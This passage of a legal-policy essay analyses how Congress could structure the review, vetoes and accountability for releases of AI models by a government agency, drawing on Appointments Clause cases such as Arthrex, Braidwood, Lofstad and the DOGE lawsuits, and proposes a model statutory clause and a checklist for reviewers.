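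At the first stage the officials reviewed plans for testing the weapon and keeping it under human control, and at the second they looked for evidence that the plans had worked. Some systems were exempt, including certain supervised defenses against missile attacks on bases and ships. The Deputy Secretary could also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

A training run and a release are related in the same way. When the release director approves a run, the model doesn't exist yet, so the approval can be based only on forecasts and promised safeguards. It should never count as permission to deploy the finished model. The directive's waiver is harder to copy. An Administrator might need to skip the hold period to give the armed forces quick access to a model during a crisis, but it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require the government to publish weights.

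Because neither policy is a statute, a President can replace the memorandum and a secretary can replace the directive without asking Congress. A drafter should confirm that each is still in force before citing it as current practice. Congress would be wise to write the AI agency's most important tier, the one that requires the Administrator's own signature, into the statute, where it would be harder to change.

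### An Administrator's quarter

Whether these rules are workable depends on how many approvals the agency issues. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, describes Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a developer would release about seven models a quarter.

Suppose the government-run developer matches that. In one quarter its release director approves five large training runs, 12 internal deployments, six releases as a service, one publication of weights and 120 minor updates. All approvals except those for minor updates carry a ten-day hold. The Administrator works 50 hours a week, or 650 hours in the quarter. The table compares the time she would need to read every file in full with the time needed if the statute sorted them. All the hours are invented.

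| Approval | Number | Hours to read every file | Hours with sorting | How she reviews them with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 | 50 | 20 | A two-hour summary of each, and one full file |
| Internal deployments | 12 | 96 | 48 | A two-hour summary of each, and three full files |
| Releases as a service | 6 | 120 | 120 | Every file in full |
| Publication of weights | 1 | 40 | 40 | The file in full, with a written decision |
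| Minor updates | 120 | 120 | 13 | A weekly list, one hour each |
| Total | 144 | 426 | 241 | |

Reading everything would take about two-thirds of her working time, which is impossible for someone who also has to run the agency, testify to Congress and answer to the secretary. She would soon be signing files she had barely opened. Sorting cuts that share to 37 percent, which is still heavy but realistic if Congress regards these decisions as the most important part of her job.

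Most of the saving comes from minor updates, so their definition is important. If the release director wrongly classifies a much stronger model as a minor update, the most dangerous approval of the quarter may reach the Administrator as one line in a weekly list. The Administrator should therefore set the standard for what counts as minor.

Some weeks would also be busier than the average. Suppose the files for three releases as a service and one publication of weights all reach her on the same day. Reading them would take 100 hours, but ten days include only six to eight working days, or 60 to 80 hours even if she cancels everything else. She would sensibly read the three service files first, because silence would approve them. The weights would have to wait, which does no harm if publishing them requires her signature. If silence approved weights as well, any file she had not reached by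 the tenth day would be approved unread.

The hold period itself would delay each model by ten days, but the agency could still release as many models. At Google DeepMind's pace of about one new model every 12 days, or seven in the quarter, a model would nearly always be waiting. The agency could keep up that pace because hold periods can overlap and staff can prepare for a launch during the hold.

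### A model clause

Congress could put most of these choices into a short provision:

> (a) The release director shall send each approval, with the evidence for it, to the Administrator on the day of signing.
>
> (b) The Administrator may at any time review any decision of the release director, including a decision that a change is a minor update, and may affirm, change or reverse it for any reason, including a different judgment of the risk.
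>
> (c) An approval takes effect ten days after the Administrator receives it, unless the Administrator affirms it sooner or calls it up for review. An approval that the Administrator calls up has no effect until the Administrator affirms it. An approval that takes effect without review is the decision of the Administrator.
>
> (d) Subsection (c) does not delay a withdrawal or a minor update, as the Administrator defines that term by rule.
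>
> (e) An approval to publish a model's weights, or to deploy a model above a level of danger that the Administrator sets by rule, takes effect only when the Administrator affirms it in writing. Only the Administrator may perform this duty.
>
> (f) The Administrator shall give written reasons for each reversal and for each decision under subsection (e).
>
> (g) The ten days in subsection (c) run only while someone may lawfully exercise the Administrator's powers.

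| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "on the day of signing, with the evidence" | They ensure that the Administrator hears of each approval while she can still stop it. |
| "may at any time review" | "May" gives her the discretion that *Arthrex* requires without obliging her to read everything. "At any time" lets her shut down a service after its release. |
| "any decision" | These words cover internal deployment and withdrawal, which a list of approvals could easily omit. |
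| "a different judgment of the risk" | They prevent a court from confining her to correcting obvious errors. |
| "has no effect until the Administrator affirms it" | They stop the clock once she has opened a review. |
| "is the decision of the Administrator" | As at the Securities and Exchange Commission, they make the confirmed officer answerable for approvals that she lets pass. |
| "does not delay a withdrawal" | They let the release director shut down a dangerous model immediately. |
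| "until the Administrator affirms it in writing" | They reverse the effect of silence for weights and for the most dangerous models, even if the agency plans to use those models only internally. |
| "Only the Administrator may perform this duty" | They forbid delegation and bring the Vacancies Reform Act into play when her office is empty. |
| "written reasons" | They make it harder for her to change how much risk the government accepts without telling anyone. |
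| "do not run while no person may lawfully exercise" | They prevent approvals from taking effect by default during a vacancy. |

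## Officials who can block a release but not approve one

The model clause lets the Administrator reverse the release director's refusals as well as approvals. Many people who worry about AI safety would prefer that someone's refusal be final. OpenAI's proposed training procedure, for example, would let any one of several senior managers veto a run. Justice Breyer's argument in *Arthrex* for insulating experts from politics supports the same preference.

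Suppose Congress adds a chief safety officer, whom the secretary appoints without a Senate vote. The officer can't release a model, but no model may leave the agency while the officer objects, and the statute calls the objection "final". The objection is therefore a final decision in the sense used for the inventory. A final approval probably requires a principal officer, but it is less clear that a final refusal does.

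### What the Supreme Court said about refusals

The challengers in *Braidwood* objected that the Secretary of Health and Human Services could not force the Task Force to award a high grade. The Supreme Court first doubted this, because the Secretary could, at least in some situations, dismiss members who refused to give a service an A or B and appoint others who would. Similarly, the secretary in charge of the AI agency could dismiss the safety officer and ask a successor to withdraw the objection the same day.

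Justice Kavanaugh saw "less cause for concern" when the Task Force declined to grade a service, even if the Secretary could not force it to give a grade, because insurers could still choose whether to cover the service. A refusal to release a model likewise requires nothing of private developers, who may go on selling their own models. But an insurer could cover an ungraded screening, whereas nobody can use the agency's model until the safety officer withdraws the objection. The objection also restricts the Administrator, and Kavanaugh was not discussing limits on a superior's freedom to act.

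His more fundamental answer was that a superior need not be able to compel a subordinate "to take an affirmative act affecting private parties". Nobody could dictate the first decisions of the judges in *Edmond* or *Arthrex*. This rule would protect a release director who refused to sign an approval that the Administrator could sign herself. The safety officer's case is harder because the Administrator wants to release the model on her own authority, without asking the safety officer to do anything, and the statute forbids it.

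Defenders of the veto have a good reply in the Court's finding that the Task Force's members were inferior officers, even though they could also block a decision by the Secretary. Under the relevant part of the Affordable Care Act, the Secretary could not impose coverage without a high grade from the Task Force.

### The fishery councils' vetoes

Nine months before *Braidwood*, the Third Circuit treated a veto much more severely in *Lofstad v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned the Magnuson-Stevens Act, which created eight regional councils to help the Secretary of Commerce manage ocean fishing. The Mid-Atlantic Council has 21 voting members. State governors appoint seven, the Secretary appoints 13 from lists that governors supply, and a regional official of the National Marine Fisheries Service holds the last seat.

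The councils mostly propose plans and rules, which the Secretary may reject. But the Act required a council's consent before the Secretary could limit who may fish in a fishery, hand the management of certain fisheries to a state, or repeal a fishery plan. The last two each needed the consent of three-quarters of the council. A council could stop any of these actions by doing nothing, so the court called these powers pocket vetoes.

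Two commercial fishermen, Raymond Lofstad and Gus Lovgren, sued after the Secretary adopted the council's proposal to lower catch limits for summer flounder, scup and black sea bass. Judge Stephanos Bibas, writing for the majority, held that the vetoes gave council members significant authority. He recalled that the first complaints against the King in the Declaration of Independence were about his refusals to assent to laws. He also wrote that the framers gave the President only a veto that Congress could override, while "no one can override" the council's veto. Even an unused veto matters, because officials may avoid making proposals that they expect to be vetoed.

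The Third Circuit then held that the members were principal officers because no principal officer supervised their vetoes and they could use them against the Secretary, who is a principal officer. As a remedy, the court severed the vetoes, leaving the members as advisers, who need no particular kind of appointment. The fishermen won the judgment, but the lower catch limits stayed in force because the council had only proposed them.

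Judge Marjorie Rendell, dissenting, doubted that the councils' authority was "significant", because the Secretary, not the councils, issued the regulations. Under her reasoning, a safety official who could only block a release might not be an officer at all.

The court amended its opinion the next day without changing the judgment, as the District of Maine (2024), a federal trial court, noted in a similar case. The government let the decision stand. Harris (2025), then acting Solicitor General, told the Speaker of the House that the vetoes were rarely used and had limited practical significance.

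### Whether Braidwood changed the answer

Seventeen days after the Supreme Court decided *Braidwood*, the Department of Justice (2025) announced that it would no longer defend two of the vetoes. In a letter that did not mention *Braidwood*, the Department said that these vetoes were unconstitutional to the extent that they let councils block measures the Secretary wanted to adopt. It reasoned that council members held continuing and significant authority without a proper appointment.

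Three more appeals courts took up the councils in 2026. One case, the Fifth Circuit's *Arnesen v. Lutnick* (2026), involved a cut of about 80 percent in the commercial catch of greater amberjack. The government compared the councils' vetoes to a state governor's power to withhold consent to certain Indian casinos. Another appeals court had held that this power did not make governors federal officers, in part because they rarely used it. The Fifth Circuit found the vetoes significant no matter how often the councils used them, and severed them. Some of the fishermen's lawyers, at the Pacific Legal Foundation, say in *Federal lawsuit challenges unaccountable, unconstitutional rulemaking* that they asked the full court in May to rehear the case.

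In April 2026, the First Circuit held in *New England Fishermen's Stewardship Association v. Lutnick* that the New England council was merely advising when it proposed catch limits, relying on *Braidwood*. The judges did not decide whether the council's vetoes were valid, because the council had not used them against the fishermen, and they reversed the Maine court's order severing two of the vetoes. The government told the court that nobody had invoked the veto over limited access in the fifty years since Congress passed the Act.

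In the newest decision, *Russo v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (September 3, 2026), the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the vetoes are significant authority because the Secretary cannot override them. The court also cited *Braidwood*, but only for the point that giving advice is not significant authority.

None of these courts has applied Kavanaugh's remarks about refusals when analyzing a veto, so nobody has reconciled *Lofstad* with *Braidwood*. The most plausible distinction is who could dismiss the officials. The Secretary could replace Task Force members whose refusal he disliked. On the Gulf of Mexico council, the Secretary's appointees lose their seats only if two-thirds of the council recommends it or they have a financial conflict of interest. The state officials stay as long as they keep their state jobs.

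Only the Third Circuit has held that a veto makes its holder a principal officer. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits found that council members had significant authority but did not decide whether they were principal or inferior officers. At least six of the Gulf council's 17 members had not been appointed by the President, a court or a department head, so their appointments would have been invalid even if they were inferior officers. A safety officer appointed by the secretary would not have that defect. But a lawsuit filed in Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware would start from *Lofstad*, because those states are in the Third Circuit.

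Any of these decisions would give the hospital little help in arguing that the agency's approvals are invalid because the safety officer holds an invalid veto. In *Russo*, the court left a rule on gag grouper in force because the council had not used its vetoes to make it. Caruso (2026), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation in *Court finds constitutional violation in fishery council, lets rule stand anyway*, calls it contradictory to count an unused power when judging the council's structure and to ignore it when choosing a remedy. On the court's approach, the party best placed to sue would be someone the veto had hurt, such as a company waiting for a model that the safety officer had blocked.

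### Is a refusal to release a model final?

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use. The agency has finished a model that can find and repair such flaws, and the Administrator wants to release it this week. The safety officer objects that attackers could use the model to find new flaws just as easily.

Defenders of the veto would say that the objection preserves the status quo. The model stays in storage, and the agency can run more tests and release it later if they go well. If the Administrator publishes the weights and the safety officer turns out to be right, nobody can undo the release. They could add that the safety officer has none of the Federal Trade Commission's powers over private companies.

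But the attacks continue during the delay, and a later release can't restore records that a hospital has already lost. Frontier models also go out of date quickly, so six months of refusals may amount to a permanent ban. Voters would blame the President for the break-ins, even though the Senate had never considered the official who blocked the release. Roberts had a similar concern in *Slaughter* about officers whom the President could not dismiss. Keeping a model in storage is also a decision made on behalf of the United States.

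If the law protects the safety officer from dismissal, the objections to the veto are much stronger. The Administrator could neither overrule the officer nor have the officer replaced, which is very close to the situation in *Lofstad*. If the secretary can dismiss the officer at will, *Braidwood* probably favors the veto's defenders, though they would be asking a court to extend it to a veto over a superior. But the secretary could then quickly end the veto by replacing the officer with someone who would not block the release.

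A final veto might also fail without any court ruling on it. In *Arnesen*, the government acknowledged that it already treated the councils' vetoes as advisory. If an Administrator's lawyers told her that the safety officer's veto was also advisory, she could publish a model's weights over the officer's objection. A judge who later upheld the veto could not recall the weights.

### Halting a run or withdrawing a model

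*Braidwood* would help the safety officer less if the officer stopped a model that people already use, because that is an affirmative act. A clinic may rely on the model to read scans, and a company may have built its product on it. Both would lose something they had, unlike the insurers in *Braidwood*. Halting a training run affects fewer outsiders, but it leaves expensive computers idle and may force the agency to break promises to customers.

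The rule that a superior need not be able to compel action doesn't make the safety officer an inferior officer either, because the officer has already acted by ordering a shutdown. If no Senate-confirmed officer can lift that order, it has the same defect as the patent judges' rulings before *Arthrex*, which no superior in the executive branch could review.

An emergency order can't wait for approval. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that includes emergency powers against imminent AI threats. Congress can give the safety officer such a power if the order takes effect at once and the Administrator may lift it at any time. The statute should let the secretary lift it if the Administrator's office is vacant. It should also bar the safety officer from issuing a second order on the same evidence. Otherwise the officer could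 reissue each order the Administrator lifts.

The power to halt should not include the power to delete, because the Administrator cannot restore a model once staff have deleted the only copy. Permanent deletion should require her signature.

The fishery cases suggest another design for emergencies. A council can oblige the Secretary to issue emergency regulations by voting for them unanimously. The Third, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits all found this power insignificant, because the council cannot dictate what the regulations contain, and the Secretary can tell the federal official who sits on the council to vote no. An AI safety board could similarly have the power to make the Administrator respond to a danger, with the Administrator choosing the response. That would be lawful on the reasoning of those courts, but it is a poor way to stop a model that is attacking hospitals. The board would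 have to assemble, which is slower than having a single officer issue a reversible order, and the Administrator's representative could defeat the vote.

### Three kinds of veto

Congress could make the safety officer's objection to a release absolute. It could instead let the Administrator override the objection in writing, provided she sends her reasons to Congress, or let it lapse after a set time. The table assumes the secretary appoints the safety officer without a Senate vote.

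| Veto | Position under the cases | Protection for safety judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Weakest. Under *Lofstad* the safety officer is a principal officer. *Braidwood* may rescue the appointment if the secretary can dismiss the officer at will. | Strongest on paper. In practice it lasts until someone dismisses the officer or the government decides to ignore the veto. |
| Lapses after a set time | Uncertain. Nobody can override the objection while it lasts, but the final word returns to the Administrator. | Moderate. It buys time for tests, but the Administrator can simply wait. |
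| Administrator may override with written reasons to Congress | Safest. A confirmed officer always has the final word. | Substantial. The Administrator must take public responsibility for going ahead. |

If Congress insists on an absolute veto, it should require Senate confirmation for the safety officer. That would remove the Appointments Clause objection, even under *Lofstad*. But after *Slaughter*, the President would almost certainly have to be free to dismiss the officer, so the veto's strength would depend on how much political trouble a dismissal would cause.

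The legal risk of a veto that lapses depends on how long it lasts. A three-day veto would look like an ordinary step in the agency's procedure. A 90-day veto could outlast a model's useful life, and a court might then see little difference between it and the councils' vetoes. A safety officer who could renew a veto every 30 days would effectively hold an absolute one, so the statute should allow only one veto period for each model.

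A time limit on an objection also favors anyone willing to wait for it to expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework under which government evaluators must test models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. The strength of such a check depends on the evaluators' capacity to keep up. The safety officer's objection could likewise expire because the agency had hired too few testers, and an Administrator who controlled the testing budget would have a reason to keep it small.

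Letting the Administrator override the safety officer's veto with written reasons avoids both difficulties. Bibas objected that nobody could override the councils' veto, but the Administrator can override this one on the day she receives it. Experts decide first and an accountable superior decides last, an arrangement the Court approved in *Braidwood*. An Administrator who must tell Congress in writing that her safety officer thinks a release is dangerous, and why she disagrees, will probably think harder than one who can overrule the officer in a meeting.

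A drafter who requires an official to give reasons for a rejection should state expressly that she may reject for any reason. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, a Secretary who rejects a council's plan must explain how it conflicts with the law. Fishermen argued that the Secretary could therefore reject a plan only for legal conflicts, which would have given the councils more power. The courts read the Act as letting the Secretary reject a plan for any reason, partly to avoid a constitutional problem.

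The statute can require the Administrator to report her reasons for an override to Congress, but it can't make the override depend on a committee's consent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel executive decisions without passing a law. The statute can also require the Administrator to wait a few days after reporting. A wait would be worthwhile before she publishes weights, because it would give members of Congress time to object publicly or call the President while the government still controlled the model.

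Two subsections added to the model clause would be enough:

> (h) No one may release a model over the safety officer's written objection unless the Administrator overrides the objection in writing. The Administrator may do so for any reason, and shall send the objection and the reasons for the override to the responsible committees of Congress the same day. If the release would publish the model's weights, it may not begin until five days later.
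>
> (i) The safety officer may order staff to halt a training run or withdraw a model immediately. The Administrator may lift the order at any time, and the secretary may lift it while no one may lawfully exercise the Administrator's powers. The safety officer may not repeat an order on the same evidence or order the deletion of a model.

Subsection (h) also changes the effect of the Administrator's inaction. Once the safety officer has objected, the agency cannot release the model until the Administrator signs an override.

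## When someone else makes the real decision

With those two subsections added, the model clause gives a Senate-confirmed Administrator final authority over every release. But a statute can only give her the power to decide. Someone else may still make the decision, and her signature won't show whether that happened.

Often someone else makes the real decision because the official approves recommendations out of habit, as with the Administrator who signed sixty in a row. The sign is a long run of approvals that she signed within minutes without asking anyone a question.

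She may also read every file carefully, but too late. By the ninth day of a hold period, the agency may have promised customers a launch date and signed contracts that depend on it. She can still refuse, but it is much harder than it would have been a month earlier. A reviewer can spot this by looking for contracts and announcements dated before her decision.

More time won't help an Administrator who can't judge the evidence. A report on a model's ability to break into computers may run to hundreds of pages, and an Administrator who used to be a governor may not know which results should worry her. She will depend on whoever explains the report to her. Her written reasons will repeat the release director's phrases, and she won't ask for another test.

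An adviser outside the agency may be making the real decision. A White House assistant can't safely be given the legal authority to grant final approval, but can telephone the people who have it. The order of events reveals this, because the call comes first and the staff then assemble a file to support the decision.

A decision is hardest to notice when staff split it into small steps. For example, they might give a model to 50 outside testers, then to 5,000 "early users", and then drop the waiting list. Each step looks like a minor change to something the director has already approved, but by the end the public has the model and nobody has approved its release.

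### Who signed the health department's rules

The Pacific Legal Foundation's *But Who Rules the Rulemakers?* (2021) examined all 2,952 regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services, the department in *Braidwood*, issued from 2001 through 2017. It recorded who issued each final rule, what authority that person had, and how significant the rule was.

They found that low-level officials or career employees had issued 2,094 of the rules, or 71 percent, though the Pacific Legal Foundation's list of key findings gives the figure as "nearly 75%." Most of these rules came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Pacific Legal Foundation's *New study finds 98% of FDA rules over 17 years are unconstitutional* reports that principal officers issued 2 percent of the FDA's rules and career employees issued 1,860.

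The foundation, a law firm that sues the government over regulation, had a stake in the result. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Deep State Exposed* recounts that its lawyers were fighting an FDA rule in 2018 when they discovered that a career official had signed it. Thomas Berry, a co-author of the study, and Todd Gaziano, who directed the foundation's center on the separation of powers, both represented vaping retailers in that dispute. Their involvement is a reason for care with the word "unconstitutional", which the foundation applies to all 2,094 rules, but not a reason to distrust the count, since the government publishes its rules with the signer's name.

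That label rests on the foundation's view that only principal officers may issue binding regulations. The Supreme Court has not held this, and it lets inferior officers make important decisions that a superior can reverse. The foundation has a stronger argument about career employees who held no office, because issuing a binding rule looks like significant authority, which only an officer may exercise.

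The department issued about 174 rules a year, or more than three a week, so its leaders understandably delegated the signing. Gaziano and Berry wanted the President to order that a Senate-confirmed officer sign every rule. Such an order would have changed who signed the rules, but it would not have shown that anyone new had read them. The count is limited as evidence for the same reason, since a commissioner may have worked for months on a rule that a deputy signed, and a secretary may sign a rule without reading it.

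### A ratification three years late

The vaping rule reached the D.C. Circuit in 2020. Congress had given the Secretary of Health and Human Services power to decide which products the tobacco laws cover. The Secretary delegated rulemaking to the FDA's Commissioner, who delegated it to the Associate Commissioner for Policy. In May 2016 Leslie Kux, who held that post, issued a rule treating e-cigarettes as tobacco products. A group of manufacturers, retailers and a nonprofit sued in January 2018, arguing that Kux had never been validly appointed as an officer and that the rule was therefore void.

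In April 2019, almost three years after the rule came out and more than a year into the lawsuit, Commissioner Scott Gottlieb signed a statement ratifying it as of its original date. He wrote that he had carefully reviewed the rule and been closely involved in the policy behind it.

In *Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020), Judge Rogers held that Gottlieb's statement cured any defect, so the court never decided whether Kux could issue the rule. The challengers objected that Gottlieb had acted only after they sued, but an earlier case allowed that. They also objected that he had ignored three years of new evidence about the benefits of vaping. Rogers answered that the record for the rule had closed in 2016, so Gottlieb had no duty to consider later evidence.

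The court took the ratification "at face value" because nothing in the record suggested that Gottlieb had failed to judge the rule for himself. The possibility that officials ratify a rule out of loyalty to their agency was not enough to change that. The challengers then asked the Supreme Court whether an official who ratifies a rule must meet the standard of reasoned decision-making that applies to issuing one. In June 2021, the Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jooce v. Food and Drug Administration*.

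Suppose an unappointed deputy had approved the model that the intruders used against the hospital. The Administrator could ratify the approval a year after the break-in, and a court that followed *Moose Jooce* would barely examine how she reached her decision. But if the agency had already published the model's weights, her decision would matter much less than Gottlieb's did. The companies might have escaped the rule if he had refused to ratify it, while her refusal would change nothing outside the courtroom. A court might distinguish *Moose Jooce* on that ground, but none has had to consider it.

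The model clause closes part of this gap because, if someone signs an unauthorized approval to publish weights during a vacancy, no one can ratify it later.

### The lawsuits over Elon Musk

Kux had a chain of written delegations, but Elon Musk, by the government's own account, had no formal authority to use or delegate. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order establishing the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, inside a White House technology office. Musk led it as a temporary employee who could serve no more than 130 days in a year. The Senate never confirmed him. The people who sued over his role alleged that he ordered agencies to cancel grants and dismiss workers, and ordered the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) to shut down.

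Twenty-six current and former USAID employees and contractors filed *Does v. Musk* in Maryland in February 2025. They claimed that Musk was exercising the significant authority of an officer without holding an office that Congress had created. The Department of Justice replied that USAID's own leaders were responsible for the disputed actions. On March 18, Judge Theodore Chuang found that the evidence so far indicated that Musk had decided to close the agency's headquarters and website, according to Michigan Public (2025). Chuang wrote that if advisers could bypass appointed officers this way, the Appointments Clause would be "nothing more than a technical formality", as quoted by CBS News. He ordered the government to restore employees' access to USAID's systems and to stop dismantling the agency.

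That order was in force for only a week. The Fourth Circuit paused it on March 25 and three days later, in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025), suspended it until the government's appeal was over. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum saw a strong likelihood that Musk had "functioned as an advisor to the president" and so needed no constitutional appointment. The three judges agreed on the result but disagreed about how strong the constitutional claims were, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency*.

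The case continued in the trial court. In August 2025 Chuang dismissed the claims for relief against the President, let the others proceed, and allowed the employees to sue as a class, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. The two sides then fought over evidence about who had made the decisions. The government had produced more than 2,500 pages of documents and the employees' lawyers had questioned four witnesses under oath, but the lawyers still did not know who had ordered the closing of the headquarters and the website. Chuang concluded that officials had given the key orders orally and kept no record, so in February 2026 he allowed the lawyers to question Musk and two former USAID officials.

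A month later the Fourth Circuit stopped them by a vote of two to one. The majority's order (*In re Elon Musk*, FindLaw) requires the employees to try other routes first, such as questioning lower-ranking officials, but leaves open questioning Musk later.

A group of states led by New Mexico brought a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On May 27, 2025, in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, Judge Tanya Chutkan let their Appointments Clause claim proceed. The states dropped out that December, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*, but four nonprofit groups, including the Sierra Club, had a parallel suit before Chutkan. On March 23, 2026, she let their Appointments Clause claim proceed too. Musk had left the government by then, but she held that the claim could continue against whoever succeeded him and that a court could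 still cancel policies he had started.

Chutkan dismissed another of the groups' claims, which challenged cuts at sixteen agencies together under the Administrative Procedure Act. She held that the claim was too broad because the Act requires people to challenge particular actions. An outsider who suspects that officials at an AI agency have released a model in small steps would face the same problem. Each expansion of access might seem too minor to challenge, and a challenge to the whole pattern might be too general for a court to hear.

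As of December 2026, neither case is known to have produced a final ruling on whether Musk held a principal office. Chutkan was deciding only whether to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that the groups' allegations were true. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the Supreme Court agreed in October to hear a related dispute over a watchdog group's attempt to gather evidence on whether DOGE is an agency covered by the public-records law. That case may affect how easily outsiders can find out what an adviser really did, but it doesn't involve the Appointments Clause.

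### Legal authority or actual power

Where a statute gives the final decision to a properly appointed officer, courts look mainly at legal authority. Duffy and Mascott read *Arthrex* this way, as barring Congress from giving subordinates the final decision, whatever power those subordinates have in practice.

The D.C. Circuit took the same approach in *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), which concerned layoffs at a federal agency. An unappointed staff member may have had complete responsibility for designing the layoffs and carrying them out, but the court found no violation because a properly appointed official had final authority over them. The court described staff devising policies for which such officials take responsibility as "an everyday occurrence".

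The government cited *Andrade* in Chutkan's court. She distinguished it because the staff member in that case had only prepared a plan for an official to accept or reject, whereas the groups alleged that Musk gave orders to agency officials. The government also argued that the Clause depends on a person's "de jure—not de facto" authority, so Musk could not be an officer if no law had created his office. Chutkan called this argument extraordinary, because it would let a President escape the Clause by unlawfully creating an office and filling it without the Senate.

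These rulings can be reconciled. Courts will consider actual power when deciding whether someone without a lawful office is acting as an officer, but rarely to show that a lawful officer's decision was really someone else's. Suppose a White House adviser tells the Administrator to release a model, and she signs. Under *Andrade*, the release is probably valid because she could have refused, even if she would have lost her job for refusing. If the adviser instead calls the engineers, and they open the service before she has seen the file, the case looks much more like the closing of USAID's headquarters.

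Courts are also reluctant to ask how an official made up her mind. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the challengers complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had relied too heavily on his staff's evaluation of the evidence. The Supreme Court disapproved of questioning him about his reasoning. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it repeated that judges should rarely make officials testify about their thinking. Notice & Comment's *Deposing the Sorcerer’s Apprentice* (2026) argues that this protection presupposes routine records made at the time of a decision, which DOGE did not keep. Chuang distinguished why officials acted from who made the decision. The hospital could probably demand evidence of who approved the release, but it would struggle to find out whether the Administrator had understood it.

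### When AI systems prepare the approval

A frontier developer will probably delegate its paperwork to AI systems sooner than most agencies will. Suppose one model runs the safety tests and writes the evaluation, a second summarizes it in two pages, and a third drafts the approval, including the Administrator's reasons. The Administrator then reads the two-page summary and signs the approval.

No court has ruled on an approval like this, but *Andrade* suggests that it is valid. If an official can take responsibility for a plan that a staff member devised, she can presumably do the same for one that software devised. The software holds no office, its draft binds nobody, and she was free to reject it. The hospital might reply that a staff member at least answers to a superior, but that is an argument for better management and doesn't show that the Administrator lacked the power to decide.

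The analysis changes if nobody signs each approval and the agency's computers instead open a model to customers as soon as it passes a set of tests. Someone still has to decide that passing those tests is enough. If the Administrator decided this by rule and can still stop each release, the government can argue that she made the decision in advance. Under the model clause, she would still have to affirm in writing any publication of weights. If engineers chose the tests and the passing score, and nobody above them can intervene in time, the engineers have made the final decision without an appointment that allows them to make it.

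Even the lawful version has practical problems. An Administrator with human staff may hear them disagree, and a tester who thinks a model is dangerous can ask to see her. If the same model, or several close relatives of it, wrote the evaluation, the summary and the draft, one mistake could appear in all three, and the documents would agree only because they had a common source. Whoever writes the summarizing system's instructions, possibly a junior engineer, also gains influence over every approval. For example, an instruction to concentrate on typical results could keep a rare but alarming test off the two pages.

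AI drafting also makes written reasons weaker evidence that anyone thought about the decision. A careful page of reasons used to show that someone had considered the question for at least as long as the page took to write. An AI system can write that page in seconds, and can write an equally careful one for the opposite decision.

In the hypothetical quarter, the Administrator spent 120 hours reading the files for six releases as a service. Reading a ten-minute summary of each would have taken one hour. This difference doesn't matter under the Appointments Clause, which concerns whether an officer had the power to decide, not how well she used it.

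There are good reasons for keeping this rule. A judge can read the statute to learn whether the Administrator could refuse, but can't reliably measure how carefully she considered the decision. If hasty approvals were void, anyone who disliked a decision could demand an inquiry into how she made it. Her signature also gives voters someone to blame for the break-in, whether or not she read the file.

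But accountability is supposed to make officials careful before anything goes wrong. The threat of blame does little to improve an Administrator's decisions if she can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The senators who confirmed her were voting on her judgment, and their vote does little to protect the public if she never uses it. She would be signing decisions she had not shaped, which is the reverse of Roberts's worry in *Arthrex* that a Director could shape rulings without putting his name to them.

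Agency rules can reduce the problem. Each document in a file should identify the AI system that wrote it and the employee who set the system's instructions. The Administrator should also hear about the risks from at least one person who did not help build the model. Before she approves publishing a model's weights, she should write a few sentences herself on the best argument against publication and why she rejects that argument. She could ask a model to write these sentences too, but a congressional committee could later question her about them.

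### A checklist for reviewers

An inspector general or a committee's staff could check most of this from the agency's log, without asking a court to determine what anyone was thinking.

| What to check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How many approvals did the Administrator call up, change or reverse? | None in a year, although testers objected to several | The release director knows her standards and refuses weak cases first. The Patent Office's Director also leaves most rulings alone. |
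| How much time passed between her receiving the complete file and signing? | Minutes, for a file that takes a day to read | She had followed the tests for weeks. |
| Who briefed her, and who or what wrote the briefing? | Only people who wanted the release, or the AI system that also wrote the evaluation | An independent tester checked the briefing, but the log leaves this out. |
| Did her reasons differ from the draft? | They match it word for word in every case. | She discussed the draft with staff before they finished it. |
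| Did anyone outside the agency ask for a particular result? | A call from an adviser, then a signature the same day | The President may set priorities, and the file was already complete. |
| Did any approval take effect before she could stop it? | Users had access before she received the file, or access grew in steps that nobody approved. | The change was a minor update under her own rule. |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a reviewer should look at several together. The reviewer should then choose a few approvals and ask the Administrator, without her staff in the room, what worried her most about each.

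Suppose the log for one quarter lists 24 approvals that carried a hold period. The Administrator called up none of them. She signed 20 before their holds ended, half of them within eight minutes of receiving the file. One internal deployment began two days before the release director sent her anything. The quick signatures are lawful, though they warrant a long discussion with her. The early deployment broke the statute, even if the model proved harmless, because no confirmed officer had a chance to stop it during those two days.
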